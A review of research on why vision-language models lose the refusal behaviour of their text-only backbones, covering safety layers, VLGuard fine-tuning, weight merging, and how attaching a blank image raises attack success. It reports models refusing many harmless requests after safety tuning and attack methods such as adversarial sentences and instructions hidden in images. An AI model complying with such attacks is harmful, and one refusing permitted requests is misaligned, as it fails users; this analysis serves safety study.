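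General abilities hardly changed, with the largest changes across the seven tests being a gain of 2.9 points on trivia questions and a loss of 2.0 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Lee and colleagues conclude that visual training damages safety but not the model's other knowledge. That may be too broad, given LLaVA-7B's lower MMLU score, but a general decline in ability does not explain the loss of refusal here either.

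Over-refusal falls by a large amount, but exactly how much is uncertain. Lee and colleagues found that Llama-2-Chat refused 68.0% of XSTest's safe questions, whereas Zong and colleagues' figures for the same model imply 31.6%. Different system prompts or judges might explain the gap. The paper describes two methods for counting refusals on XSTest, keyword matching in the main text and GPT-4 in an appendix. Both groups found that over-refusal fell.

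Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Vicuna-7B to check that the loss was not specific to Llama-2-Chat, and they report that text ASR rose from 11.6% to 58.7%. The four scores they give for this model exactly match those they give elsewhere for the released LLaVA-1.5-7B. They may therefore have tested the released model, whose developers did not filter the data in this way. If so, the evidence from filtered data comes mainly from one backbone.

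Even so, harmful examples in the training data are unlikely to be the main cause. Lee and colleagues still found a large loss of refusal after filtering them out, and most of the 7B model's gap on plain requests remained when Zong and colleagues fully fine-tuned it without the examples that Llama-Guard had flagged. Such examples probably made LLaVA-1.5 somewhat worse, especially the LoRA versions. Lee and colleagues don't compare filtered with unfiltered training on Llama-2-Chat, so their experiment can't show how much difference the harmful examples made.

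### Where in the model does the change happen?

Llama-2-Chat 7B processes its input in 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Each layer produces a vector for every token, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. Other researchers had already identified layers 6 to 14 as "safety layers", which matter most for recognising and declining malicious requests. Lee and colleagues asked whether visual training changes these layers.

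They gave harmful questions to the original model and to the visually trained one and compared the hidden states at the last token, layer by layer. The measure was cosine similarity:

cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Here h is the hidden state in the original model and h′ the one in the trained model. A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. Similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, fell to about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and reached about 0.2 in the deepest layers. It also declined during training.

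These figures alone are weak evidence about safety. Each layer works on the previous layer's output, so small changes add up and similarity tends to fall with depth in any fine-tuned model. The deepest layers changed more than the supposed safety layers. The low similarity in the deepest layers could also be a result of lost refusal rather than its cause, because a model about to comply needs different final hidden states from one about to refuse. The comparison also used only harmful questions, so it cannot show whether the hidden states for harmless questions changed just as much.

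In a more informative experiment, Lee and colleagues repeated the visual training several times, each time freezing the weights of one group of layers.

| Frozen layers | ASR on text | Accuracy on questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 64.3% |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3% | 65.1% |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3% | 65.2% |
| 15 to 31 | 61.6% | 48.3% |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 was the only version that reduced the attack success rate (ASR), and it did not lower accuracy on images. Freezing layers 15 to 31 did not help, even though it kept almost twice as many layers fixed. The benefit therefore depended on which layers were frozen, not just how many.

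But the frozen model still answered far more harmful requests than Llama-2-Chat, whose ASR was 10.4%. Freezing layers 6 to 14 recovered a little over a third of the loss, and about a quarter in the Vicuna version. The rest must come from changes in other layers, which can alter what layers 6 to 14 receive or what happens to their output. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The model with no frozen layers has an ASR of 58.6% in this experiment and 54.4% in the main one, though the set-up appears to be the same. Freezing layers 0 to 5 raised the ASR by nearly seven points. The 17-point reduction from freezing layers 6 to 14 is clearly larger than these differences, but one run per version is weak evidence for exactly which layers are responsible. Lee and colleagues also call for further investigation.

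The experiment shows that part of the loss depends on changes to the middle layers, but not what those changes do. They might make the model worse at recognising harmful requests, or the model might recognise them as well as before but be less likely to refuse them.

### Forgetting or a habit of answering?

That distinction also matters for the word "forgetting", which Pantazopoulos and colleagues use in their title and Zong and colleagues use for their main finding. Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on new material that doesn't exercise it, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A model that has forgotten only the tendency to decline, and can still recognise harm, is hard to distinguish from one that has learned a habit of compliance. The XSTest results in the previous section suggest that the VLMs lost only the tendency to decline, because they still distinguished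 unsafe from safe questions about as well as their backbones did.

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, tested whether fine-tuning could restore refusal without any examples of harm. They took 2,000 harmless questions about medical images, replaced the answers with a stock refusal, added 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's own data and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on the mixture. Nothing in this data shows which requests a model should refuse. Refusals made up 29% of it, so a model that could no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones should have refused both at roughly that rate.

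On MM-SafetyBench, which pairs harmful requests with related images, the model's attack success rate fell from 96.4% to 5.6%. It still answered 90.4% of XSTest's safe questions, down from 92.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that visual instruction tuning obscures a model's safety training without erasing it. They attribute this to a "compliance bias", which the model acquires because nearly all of the tuning data shows instructions being followed.

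A weakness of this design is that the refusals came from a medical dataset and the ordinary answers from LLaVA's data, so the model could have learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. That would explain why the retrained model answered 99.9% of a sample of LLaVA's own training questions but only 88.4% of harmless questions from another visual dataset, MMInstruct, all of which it had answered before retraining. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the drop to the many requests for image descriptions in the medical data. Under either explanation, the model refused 12% of these harmless questions but 94% of harmful ones, and some ability to recognise harm must account for most of that difference.

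The compliance explanation fits text-only questions less well. The same retraining raised LLaVA-7B's refusal of unsafe XSTest questions only from 75.5% to 82.0%, still below the 90.5% that Vicuna-7B refused in Zong and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues also tried adding refusals to the full visual instruction tuning of Vicuna-7B. The model refused 77.0% of the unsafe questions when refusals made up 2% of the data and 73.0% when they made up 5%, so there was no real change. If a shortage of refusals were the whole cause, adding some 33,000 of them should have had a visible effect. Perhaps the model learned to refuse only when an image was present, since the added refusals all answered questions about images, or perhaps visual training erases something that stock refusals cannot restore.

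If training on harmless image data teaches a model a habit of compliance, the model should also refuse fewer harmless questions, and most measurements show this. Zong and colleagues measured over-refusal at 26.0% for the Vicuna backbone and 8.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and Wang and colleagues measured 8.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The exception is Lee and colleagues' experiment with the same backbone, in which over-refusal barely changed (27.3% before training and 25.3% after) while the attack success rate on text rose by 47 points. That would suggest the model lost refusal only on harmful requests, but the other two groups are more likely to be right because their results agree.

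Training on harmless examples can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that presented the model as completely obedient but contained no harmful content. After five passes through the examples, its harmfulness rate rose from zero to 72.1%. This is an extreme case, because the examples explicitly taught obedience and the test prompts invoked the same persona. LLaVA's data contains only ordinary questions and answers, so it could teach obedience only implicitly.

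The strength of that implicit lesson may depend on how the backbone would have responded to the same questions. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Offset Learning* that ordinary harmless text did comparatively modest damage to newer Llama and Qwen models, and that the damage grew when training made a model answer harmless requests it had been refusing. If so, questions about everyday pictures should do relatively little damage, since a safety-tuned model has little reason to find them dangerous. But a text-only chat model may still decline them by replying that it cannot see images. Visual training would have to remove that reply, and doing so might also weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. This last step is speculative, but counting how often the backbone declines LLaVA's training questions would be a simple way to start testing it.

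## How much refusal does safety data bring back?

Developers can try to restore lost refusals by adding examples of refusal to a VLM's training data. On plain text requests, this has brought VLMs close to the refusal rate of the language models they are built from, and sometimes well above it. It works less reliably when requests are worded to get around refusals, and the strongest versions also made models refuse many harmless requests.

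### VLGuard and its two uses

Several studies use VLGuard, a dataset that Zong and colleagues built for this purpose. Its training set has 977 harmful images (such as hateful memes) and 1,023 harmless ones. Each harmful image comes with one instruction and a response that explains the problem. Each harmless image comes with two instructions, a safe one with an ordinary answer and a harmful one with a refusal. Wang and colleagues quote an example with a photo of a beer, where the safe instruction is to name the brand and the harmful one is to explain how to make a fake ID to buy it. In total there are about 3,000 instruction-response pairs, which GPT-4 wrote with access to the images.

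In mixed fine-tuning, developers add VLGuard to the visual instruction tuning data. For LLaVA-1.5, it makes up only 0.3% of the total. In post-hoc fine-tuning, they train the finished VLM further on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples. The second method takes less than an hour on two A100 GPUs for LLaVA-7B and also works for models whose original training data is not public.

The table shows the share of text-only requests that each model answered, again by keyword matching.

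| Model | AdvBench | AdvBench with added sentence | XSTest, unsafe questions | XSTest, safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (backbone) | 3.28% | 69.42% | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-7B | 6.45% | 78.27% | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| LLaVA-7B, mixed | 0.19% | 10.58% | 4.0% | 82.4% |
| LLaVA-7B, post-hoc | 0.00% | 13.08% | 6.0% | 80.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (backbone) | 0.00% | 7.50% | 3.0% | 68.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.04% | 22.50% | 16.5% | 88.8% |
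| MiniGPT-v2, mixed | 0.00% | 5.10% | 4.0% | 84.0% |
| MiniGPT-v2, post-hoc | 3.00% | 4.81% | 6.0% | 81.2% |

MiniGPT-v2 returned to roughly its backbone's level of refusal, and LLaVA-7B refused more than its own backbone, Vicuna. With the added sentence, Vicuna answered more than two thirds of the harmful requests, while the mixed LLaVA answered about a tenth. Since Vicuna was never that resistant, training on VLGuard must have added resistance to LLaVA as well as restoring what it had lost.

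The repaired models also answered more of the safe questions than their backbones. d′, which measures how well a model separates unsafe from safe questions, is 2.68 for the mixed LLaVA-7B and 1.95 for Vicuna-7B. An increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Keyword matching may make these results look better than they are, because models trained on VLGuard tend to refuse with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Zong and colleagues also ran a blind human evaluation of responses to harmful prompts, in which three people preferred the repaired LLaVA-7B's responses to the unrepaired model's more than 90% of the time. This evaluation did not compare the repaired model with Vicuna.

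### Why can refusal return for images but not for text?

Lee and colleagues got a different result when they mixed VLGuard into the filtered data for their visual training of Llama-2-Chat. The image ASR below is averaged over three benchmarks of harmful requests with images, and image accuracy over three tests of visual understanding.

| Model | Text ASR | Image ASR | Refusal of safe XSTest questions | Image accuracy |
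|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B (backbone) | 10.4% | – | 68.0% | – |
| Visual training only | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| VLGuard mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
| VLGuard afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | about 42% |

Mixing nearly eliminated harmful answers to requests with images and barely reduced accuracy, but it recovered only about a fifth of the refusal lost on text. The improvement on requests with images was also uneven. On SIUO, a benchmark where the text and image are each harmless but dangerous in combination, the mixed model still had an attack success rate of 39.5%.

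Zong and colleagues saw text refusal return, while Lee and colleagues mostly did not, and the choice of backbone doesn't explain the difference. When Lee and colleagues repeated the mixing with Vicuna-7B, they still measured a text ASR of 51.1%, compared with 11.6% for Vicuna itself. A more likely reason is that their test was harder. Mixing closed about half of the gap to Llama-2-Chat on SorryBench, where most requests are direct, but only a fifth of it on WildJailbreak's adversarial requests. The sentence that Zong and colleagues added to AdvBench is also adversarial, but it leaves the request itself direct. The two groups also used different judges.

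Refusal might return for images first because of what the training data contains. Every VLGuard example includes an image, while the text-only conversations in the LLaVA-1.5 data mixed with it nearly always show the assistant doing what the user asks. A model can fit both by refusing harmful requests that come with an image and complying with those that don't. When the model is trained on VLGuard afterwards, those text-only conversations are no longer in the data, so refusal can spread to text more freely. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation. They argue that safety tuning and visual training pull the model in different directions, because VLGuard changed the model's hidden states on harmful questions much more than further chat training did. But here too, the change in hidden states may only reflect the switch from answering to refusing.

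In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that refusal can depend on the presence of an image. They fine-tuned two finished VLMs on VLGuard, then gave them harmless instructions with and without a plain white image. Qwen2-VL-7B refused 17.6% of the instructions as text alone and 42.2% with the white image. InternVL2.5-8B refused 38.0% and 48.7%. These are negative attachment gaps of about 25 and 11 points. The white image contained no information about the request, so the models had apparently learned to treat an image as a reason for caution.

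Safety data without images has the opposite weakness, doing little to stop models from answering harmful requests that include images. When Zong and colleagues replaced VLGuard with a text-only safety dataset, LLaVA-7B answered none of the plain AdvBench requests. But it still answered 85% of VLGuard's harmful instructions about harmless images, barely fewer than without safety data, and 87% of the requests in FigStep, a benchmark that puts the harmful instruction inside the image as written text. With VLGuard, both figures were below 1%.

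Preference training gave a similar result. Lee and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They started from Tulu-2 7B, which has the same architecture as Llama 2 but had no preference training, so that any effect of preference training would come from their own data.

| Tulu-2 after visual training | SorryBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | Image ASR | Refusal of safe XSTest questions |
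|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 36.9% | 68.3% | 95.4% | 14.4% |
| Text-only preferences (SafeRLHF) | 19.6% | 43.7% | 90.8% | 18.8% |
| Preferences with images (SPA-VL) | 4.6% | 25.4% | 14.0% | 42.0% |

The text-only preferences hardly affected requests with images. SPA-VL's preferences helped with both kinds of request, and helped more with text than the text-only preferences did. Refusal learned with images can therefore carry over to text, even if it doesn't always. But images may not be why SPA-VL worked better, because the datasets also differ in content and the models refused harmless questions at very different rates. Lee and colleagues don't give Tulu-2's scores before visual training, but when they repeated the experiment with Vicuna, SPA-VL lowered text ASR to 33.9%, still almost three times the backbone's 11.6%.

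### What does tuning afterwards cost?

In Lee and colleagues' tests, training on VLGuard afterwards was the only one of these methods that lowered text ASR below the backbone's level. They conclude that it also made the model overcautious and worse at understanding images, though both conclusions need some qualification.

The repaired model refused 73.2% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 68.0% for its backbone, Llama-2-Chat. That is a difference of 13 questions out of 250, which could be chance. The Vicuna version is much stronger evidence that safety data increases over-refusal, which rose from 27.3% in the backbone to 92.8% in the repaired model.

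The fall in image accuracy comes mostly from one benchmark. Accuracy on MME, which has questions with two possible answers, fell from 61.2% to 2.0%, while accuracy on the other two benchmarks fell by only 5.2 and 2.8 points. Random guessing would score about 50% on MME, so the model must have refused or answered in a form that the scoring didn't recognise. The MME score is therefore a poor measure of the model's ability to interpret images, though a user would still find the model useless for these questions.

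Much of the lost helpfulness may come from leaving out ordinary examples. Lee and colleagues mention only VLGuard as the data for this step, whereas Zong and colleagues added 5,000 ordinary examples. Without those examples, LLaVA-7B answered 41.6% of XSTest's safe questions instead of 80.8%. Text-only examples from Alpaca worked as well as LLaVA's own data, so the ordinary examples apparently don't need to contain images.

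Lee and colleagues propose weight merging as a cheaper way to balance safety and usefulness. They took the model trained on VLGuard afterwards (θ_safe) and a second copy of the same VLM with extra training on conversations about images (θ_chat), and averaged their weights:

θ_merged = α · θ_safe + (1 − α) · θ_chat

They tried different values of α and chose 0.4, so the merged model takes 40% of its weights from the safe model. Its ASR was 0.3% on text and 0.7% with images. Its image accuracy was 61.6%, less than three points below that of the VLM without safety tuning.

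The merged model refused as reliably as the safe one despite the smaller share. Both models started from the same VLM, with weights θ_VL, so the formula can also be written as

θ_merged = θ_VL + 0.4 · (θ_safe − θ_VL) + 0.6 · (θ_chat − θ_VL)

Merging thus applies 40% of the change that VLGuard made. If this is enough to bring the attack success rate close to zero, the full change was probably larger than necessary, which would also explain the over-refusal.

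The results with Vicuna are more mixed. Merging cut over-refusal from 92.8% to 31.1%, close to the backbone's 27.3%, but image accuracy was only 49.4%, down from 61.1% before safety tuning. Lee and colleagues also chose α using the same benchmarks they report results on, which makes the merged model look somewhat better than it would on new tests. They did not compare merging with post-hoc tuning that includes ordinary examples, which might have achieved the same balance without a second model.

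### Does the safety data need to contain harmful requests?

Collecting harmful images and writing careful refusals takes work, so Wang and colleagues tested which parts of VLGuard matter. They replaced its images with random harmless ones, removed the safe instructions or cut every refusal down to one stock sentence. With each of these changes, LLaVA-7B's ASR on MM-SafetyBench stayed below 0.2%. One of the four models they tested, a LLaVA-NeXT model built on Llama 3, needed the original images. Its ASR on FigStep rose from zero to 38.4% with random images.

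They then also removed the harmful requests, in the experiment described earlier, which used stock refusals of harmless medical questions. Here is how those refusals compare with VLGuard when each is applied afterwards with 5,000 ordinary examples.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench ASR: original / VLGuard / stock refusals | Unsafe XSTest questions refused: original / VLGuard / stock refusals |
|---|---|---|
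| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 96.4% / 0.2% / 5.6% | 75.5% / 96.5% / 82.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 97.8% / 0.4% / 1.8% | 84.5% / 97.0% / 90.5% |
| Yi-VL-6B | 93.5% / 0.2% / 3.6% | 41.5% / 93.0% / 67.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral-7B) | 99.9% / 0.2% / 2.6% | 58.5% / 89.5% / 65.5% |

For requests with images, stock refusals worked nearly as well as curated data. On text, they achieved only about a quarter to a half of VLGuard's improvement, and neither LLaVA model returned to the refusal rate of its Vicuna backbone. But stock refusals caused less over-refusal. LLaVA-7B answered 90.4% of XSTest's safe questions after training on them and 77.2% after training on VLGuard.

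Curated data also has a clear advantage in mixed fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues made stock refusals 2% of LLaVA's full training data, some 13,000 examples, the ASR on FigStep stayed at 99.4%. Zong and colleagues had cut it from 90.4% to zero by mixing in VLGuard, with far fewer examples. VLGuard also made up a much smaller share of the data, which counts against Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the share of refusals must be large enough. More likely, a few refusals can teach a model a lot if the refused requests have something harmful in common. Wang and colleagues' refusals were of harmless medical questions, which have no such pattern to learn, except perhaps that the model should refuse questions about medical images.

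### Safety tuning on newer models

Work on newer VLMs mostly tests safety with images and doesn't compare the safety-tuned model with its backbone on harmful text. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), for example, compares five sets of preference data on models that include Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, and measures their safety on harmful requests with images. This research therefore gives better evidence about the side effects of safety tuning than about how much of a backbone's refusal it restores.

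The loss of accuracy from safety data varies a lot between models. In Ding and colleagues' tests, training on VLGuard lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on a benchmark with several images per question by 17 points, but InternVL2.5-8B's by only 2. They attributed the loss to VLGuard's short refusals and had a larger model rewrite them to first explain why the request was unsafe. With the rewritten responses, Qwen2-VL-7B lost only about one point on the same benchmark.

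Ding and colleagues also used MSSBench, which pairs the same harmless-sounding question with one image that makes it safe to answer and another that makes it dangerous. After VLGuard, InternVL2.5 responded correctly in 63.3% of the safe situations and 60.3% of the dangerous ones. They take this as a sign that the model refuses most images without recognising danger. But a model that ignored the images would refuse equally often in both situations, so the two figures would add up to about 100% rather than 124%. The sum was 103% before VLGuard, so the model had learned to make some use of the image. With the rewritten responses, the model was correct in 88.3% of the safe situations and 35.4% of the dangerous ones, which again adds up to 124%. For this model, rewriting seems to have made refusal less frequent without making it more accurate.

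Refusal can also fail to carry over from one form of answer to another. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B to respond to harmful questions about images with either a written answer or a box around the relevant object. On their main set of directly harmful requests, the model refused 78.0% of the time when asked for a written answer but only 9.7% when asked for a box. Training on written refusals raised the refusal rate for written answers to 86.5% but lowered the rate for boxes to 1.8%. The training data still included ordinary requests for boxes, all of which the model was supposed to fulfil, much as LLaVA's data includes text-only conversations with compliant answers.

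Training on refusals of requests for boxes improved refusal in both forms, to 94.2% for boxes and 95.6% for written answers. But without harmless examples that called for written answers, the model refused 55.0% of the harmless requests in MOSSBench, a test of over-refusal with images, up from 15.3%. Adding both forms of safety data reduced this to 24.7%. VLGuard may be a poor fit for some newer models. Shayegani and colleagues cite a result by Rong and colleagues (2026) in which training on VLGuard raised refusal on MOSSBench from 21.0% to 95.0% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B.

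## What happens when a blank, noisy or unrelated image is added to a harmful question?

Adding a blank image made harmful requests more likely to succeed in most of the 2023 and 2024 assistants that researchers tested without fine-tuning on safety data such as VLGuard. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to about 2% of one set of harmful questions when it received only the text, and to 57% when a blank image came with them. The size of this attachment gap depends heavily on the questions, and published results for this model alone range from 4 to 55 points. After fine-tuning on VLGuard, two models refused more harmless instructions when a plain white image came with them.

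### Why test with an image that shows nothing?

An ordinary picture can change a model's answer by adding information to the question, hinting at what the user wants or making a harmful request look like part of an innocent task. A blank image does none of this, so if a model refuses the same question less often when one is attached, the cause must be the presence of an image.

Many safety benchmarks for VLMs change the words along with the picture, which makes their results hard to interpret. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on eight kinds of harmful request from MM-SafetyBench. On average, 81.9% of the model's answers were harmless when the questions came as text, and 85.0% when they came with pictures from an image generator. But the version with pictures uses different text, which usually leaves out the harmful part of the request, so this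 apparent small negative attachment gap doesn't show that the pictures made the model safer. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) also objects to this kind of data because, when both the wording and the image change, nobody can tell which of them changed the answer.

### One set of questions in five versions

Liu and colleagues kept the questions fixed and varied what came with them. Their main dataset, VLSafe, has 1,110 harmful questions, each paired with a harmless photograph that the model doesn't need to answer the question. For example, one question asks how to use skis to hurt other people, and its photograph shows a skier.

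Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 at two sizes and ShareGPT4V, a similar model with 7 billion parameters. All three are built on Vicuna. The models received each question in five versions: alone, with a written caption of the photograph, with a blank image, with the photograph under a layer of random noise, and with the original photograph. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

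| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.91 | 0.68 | 4.13 |
| Question and caption | 5.52 | 1.25 | 5.32 |
| Question and blank image | 56.87 | 38.51 | 52.36 |
| Question and noisy photograph | 57.21 | 32.88 | 55.29 |
| Question and original photograph | 61.53 | 31.80 | 57.09 |

Since the study treats every safe answer as a refusal, the attachment gap for LLaVA-7B with a blank image is

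(100 − 1.91) − (100 − 56.87) = 54.96 points

The same calculation gives 37.83 points for LLaVA-13B and 48.23 for ShareGPT4V. Differences this large can't be due to chance. LLaVA-7B's percentages correspond to 17 unsafe answers without an image and 505 with a blank one, out of 888 questions. (Liu and colleagues set aside a fifth of VLSafe for another purpose, and these two percentages only work out to whole answers with the remaining 888. The figures for LLaVA with the original photographs fit all 1,110 questions, so the bottom row may cover a slightly different set.)

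The first row comes from the finished VLMs, not the original Vicuna, so the total gap could be larger or smaller than 55 points.

The captions gave the models some of the photographs' content in words, but unsafe answers rose by less than four points in all three models. A blank image has none of that content, yet it raised unsafe answers by 38 to 55 points. Receiving an image therefore mattered much more than what the photographs showed.

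The judge may have made the gap look smaller than it is. If LLaVA replied to a blank image by saying it could see nothing, the judge would probably have counted that as a refusal. The study also doesn't report refusal rates for harmless questions with and without a blank image, so we can't calculate d′ to check whether the models still distinguished harmful questions from harmless ones.

Fine-tuning on safety data can nearly eliminate the attachment gap. After either form of VLGuard fine-tuning, both sizes of LLaVA gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of VLSafe questions paired with a blank image, so any remaining gap on these questions must have been smaller than one percentage point.

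### How does the attachment gap compare with the tuning gap?

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, ran all three measurements needed to split the total gap. Their uninformative image was a blank 500 by 500 pixel image. Their 750 harmful instructions, which GPT-4 helped to write, cover violence, financial crime, privacy violations, self-harm and animal abuse. Later papers call this dataset HADES, after an attack method in the same paper.

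The classifier Beaver-dam-7B judged whether each answer was harmful. The table therefore shows attack success rates, and the gaps are increases in harmful answers rather than decreases in refusals.

| VLM | Backbone, text | VLM, text | VLM, blank image | Tuning gap | Attachment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28.93% | 26.13% | 54.13% | −2.80 | 28.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA version | 28.93% | 26.67% | 51.73% | −2.26 | 25.06 |
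| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.13% | 8.67% | 34.00% | 8.54 | 25.33 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.13% | 2.80% | 8.80% | 2.67 | 6.00 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | – | 0.00% | 23.33% | – | 23.33 |
| GPT-4V | – | 4.80% | 3.87% | – | −0.93 |

LLaVA's entire loss comes from the attachment gap. On plain text, it gave slightly fewer harmful answers than Vicuna, though the 2.8-point difference could easily be chance. Zong and colleagues did find a tuning gap for LLaVA, but they used different questions, and Vicuna answered far fewer of the plain ones. MiniGPT-v2 became less safe at both steps, but adding the image accounted for three quarters of the total loss.

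Much of the loss that Pantazopoulos and colleagues measured may therefore have appeared only because an image was present.

MiniGPT-4 is a useful check on the method because its developers kept the language model frozen, so without an image it should answer exactly as Llama-2-Chat does. It gave 21 harmful answers where Llama-2-Chat gave one, so something other than the weights must have differed, perhaps the prompt format or the generation settings. A gap of two or three points in this table that looks like an effect of tuning could therefore have another cause.

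MiniGPT-4 also has an attachment gap of 6 points, or 45 more harmful answers. If differences in format don't also explain this gap, an image can weaken refusal even in a language model that has had no visual training. The effect was much smaller than in MiniGPT-v2, which has the same backbone but a LoRA-tuned language model. Li and colleagues conclude that training more parameters does more damage. The two LLaVA versions support this only weakly, since their results with a blank image differ by just 18 answers out of 750.

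The results for the two commercial models need more caution. Li and colleagues compare them with Gemini Pro and GPT-4, but the table omits those figures because neither model counts as a released backbone here. Gemini Pro Vision gave no harmful answers on plain text. It may have refused everything, or Google's service may have blocked the requests or returned errors when no image was present. In the second case, the 23-point gap would partly measure how the service handles requests. GPT-4V gave fewer harmful answers with a blank image (29) than without an image (36), a difference that chance could explain.

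Wei and colleagues report one of this study's figures slightly differently from the original paper. They write that a blank image increases LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate on HADES by 28.13%, which must mean percentage points, because in relative terms the rate more than doubled. The original paper's table gives a rise of 28.00 points from text alone. It also prints "+25.20" beside the blank-image result, but that is the total increase over Vicuna.

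### Why does the choice of questions matter so much?

Liu and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they ran their five versions on a second dataset, JailbreakLLMs, which they describe as a collection of jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sources. They removed two topics unrelated to safety and paired each of the remaining 330 prompts with a photograph.

| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
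|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 12.73 | 3.03 | 10.23 |
| Prompt and caption | 4.85 | 1.82 | 8.33 |
| Prompt and blank image | 23.94 | 16.29 | 23.86 |
| Prompt and noisy photograph | 25.76 | 14.77 | 24.24 |
| Prompt and photograph | 21.52 | 12.42 | 19.32 |

With a blank image, the attachment gap was 11 to 14 points, compared with 38 to 55 on VLSafe. Both tests used the same judge and models, so neither can explain the difference.

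Starting refusal rates also don't explain why a blank image had a stronger effect on VLSafe than on JailbreakLLMs, because the difference remains when the drops are measured in z-scores. On VLSafe, the image lowered refusal by 2.2 for both LLaVA models and 1.8 for ShareGPT4V. On JailbreakLLMs, it lowered refusal by 0.4 and 0.9 for the LLaVA models and 0.6 for ShareGPT4V.

*VLM-GUARD* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds two results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, bringing the total across studies to five. The researchers tested 100 plain harmful questions from the MaliciousInstruct dataset and 100 prompts that combine some of those questions with well-known jailbreak wordings. They used Llama-Guard to judge the responses.

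| Questions | Text only | With blank image | Attachment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSafe | 1.9% | 56.9% | 55.0 |
| HADES | 26.1% | 54.1% | 28.0 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 15% | 34% | 19 |
| JailbreakLLMs | 12.7% | 23.9% | 11.2 |
| MaliciousInstruct with jailbreak wording | 42% | 46% | 4 |

The gap is positive in every row, so all the studies found that a blank image made LLaVA-7B less safe, though the size of the effect varied. The bottom row is the weakest evidence, because a difference of 4 answers out of 100 could easily be due to chance.

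The two smallest gaps both come from jailbreak prompts. This may be because the wording alone already gets the model to comply more often, which leaves less refusal for an image to remove. The two MaliciousInstruct rows are the best test of this because they use the same judge and many of the same requests. Their gaps differ by 15 points, but with so few questions the margin of error is about 18 points.

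This explanation fits JailbreakLLMs less well. LLaVA-7B refused 87% of those prompts as text, so an image could have lowered the refusal rate considerably. The prompts may also be less adversarial than their name suggests. LLaVA-13B gave unsafe answers to only 3% of them as text, whereas one extra sentence made it answer 74% of AdvBench requests in Zong and colleagues' test.

VLSafe is the outlier. Without an image, LLaVA-7B refused almost all of VLSafe's questions, but with a blank image it answered about as many as it did on HADES. One possible reason is that the questions go with everyday photographs and often mention what is in them, such as the skis. In that respect they resemble LLaVA's training data, in which questions about everyday scenes came with an image and an answer. The model may have learned to treat any image as a sign that it should answer this kind of question. None of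 these studies tested this explanation. A simple test would be to reword VLSafe's requests so that they no longer mention anything a photograph might show, and then measure again how much a blank image reduces refusal.

Topic probably matters too. On HADES, LLaVA-7B's attachment gap was 16 points for animal abuse and 40 for privacy violations, so datasets with different mixes of topics could produce quite different averages.

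### Does it matter what the image shows?

Blank and noisy images had nearly the same effect in Liu and colleagues' tests. The largest difference was 5.6 points, for LLaVA-13B on VLSafe, where the blank image harmed safety more. The other five differences were three points or less, and neither kind of image was consistently worse. The noisy images were photographs with noise added, so some of their content may still have been recognisable, which makes them a less clean control than pure noise.

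Harmless photographs also had much the same effect as blank images. On VLSafe, the rate of unsafe answers was about five points higher with the original photographs than with blank images in LLaVA-7B and ShareGPT4V, but seven points lower in LLaVA-13B. On JailbreakLLMs, it was 2 to 5 points lower with photographs in all three models. Pantazopoulos and colleagues saw a similar reversal with adversarial prompts, but in each model the difference on JailbreakLLMs is small enough to be due to chance.

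It is also unclear whether the JailbreakLLMs photographs count as unrelated. They come from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Liu and colleagues call them "related" to the prompts in one part of the paper but say elsewhere that they retrieved them at random. If the retrieval was random, this is the only result here with figures for unrelated photographs, with an attachment gap of about 9 points for each model.

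Gou and colleagues also tested five VLMs on VLSafe with and without its photographs, using GPT-4 and manual checks to judge the answers. Nearly all the answers were harmless without the photographs, but the harmless share fell to about 20% with them in every model except Qwen-VL-Chat. Liu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that even a blank image can break a model's safety training. However, the study compares answers given with a photograph to answers given with no image, so it supports the slightly different claim that a harmless picture related to the question can do so.

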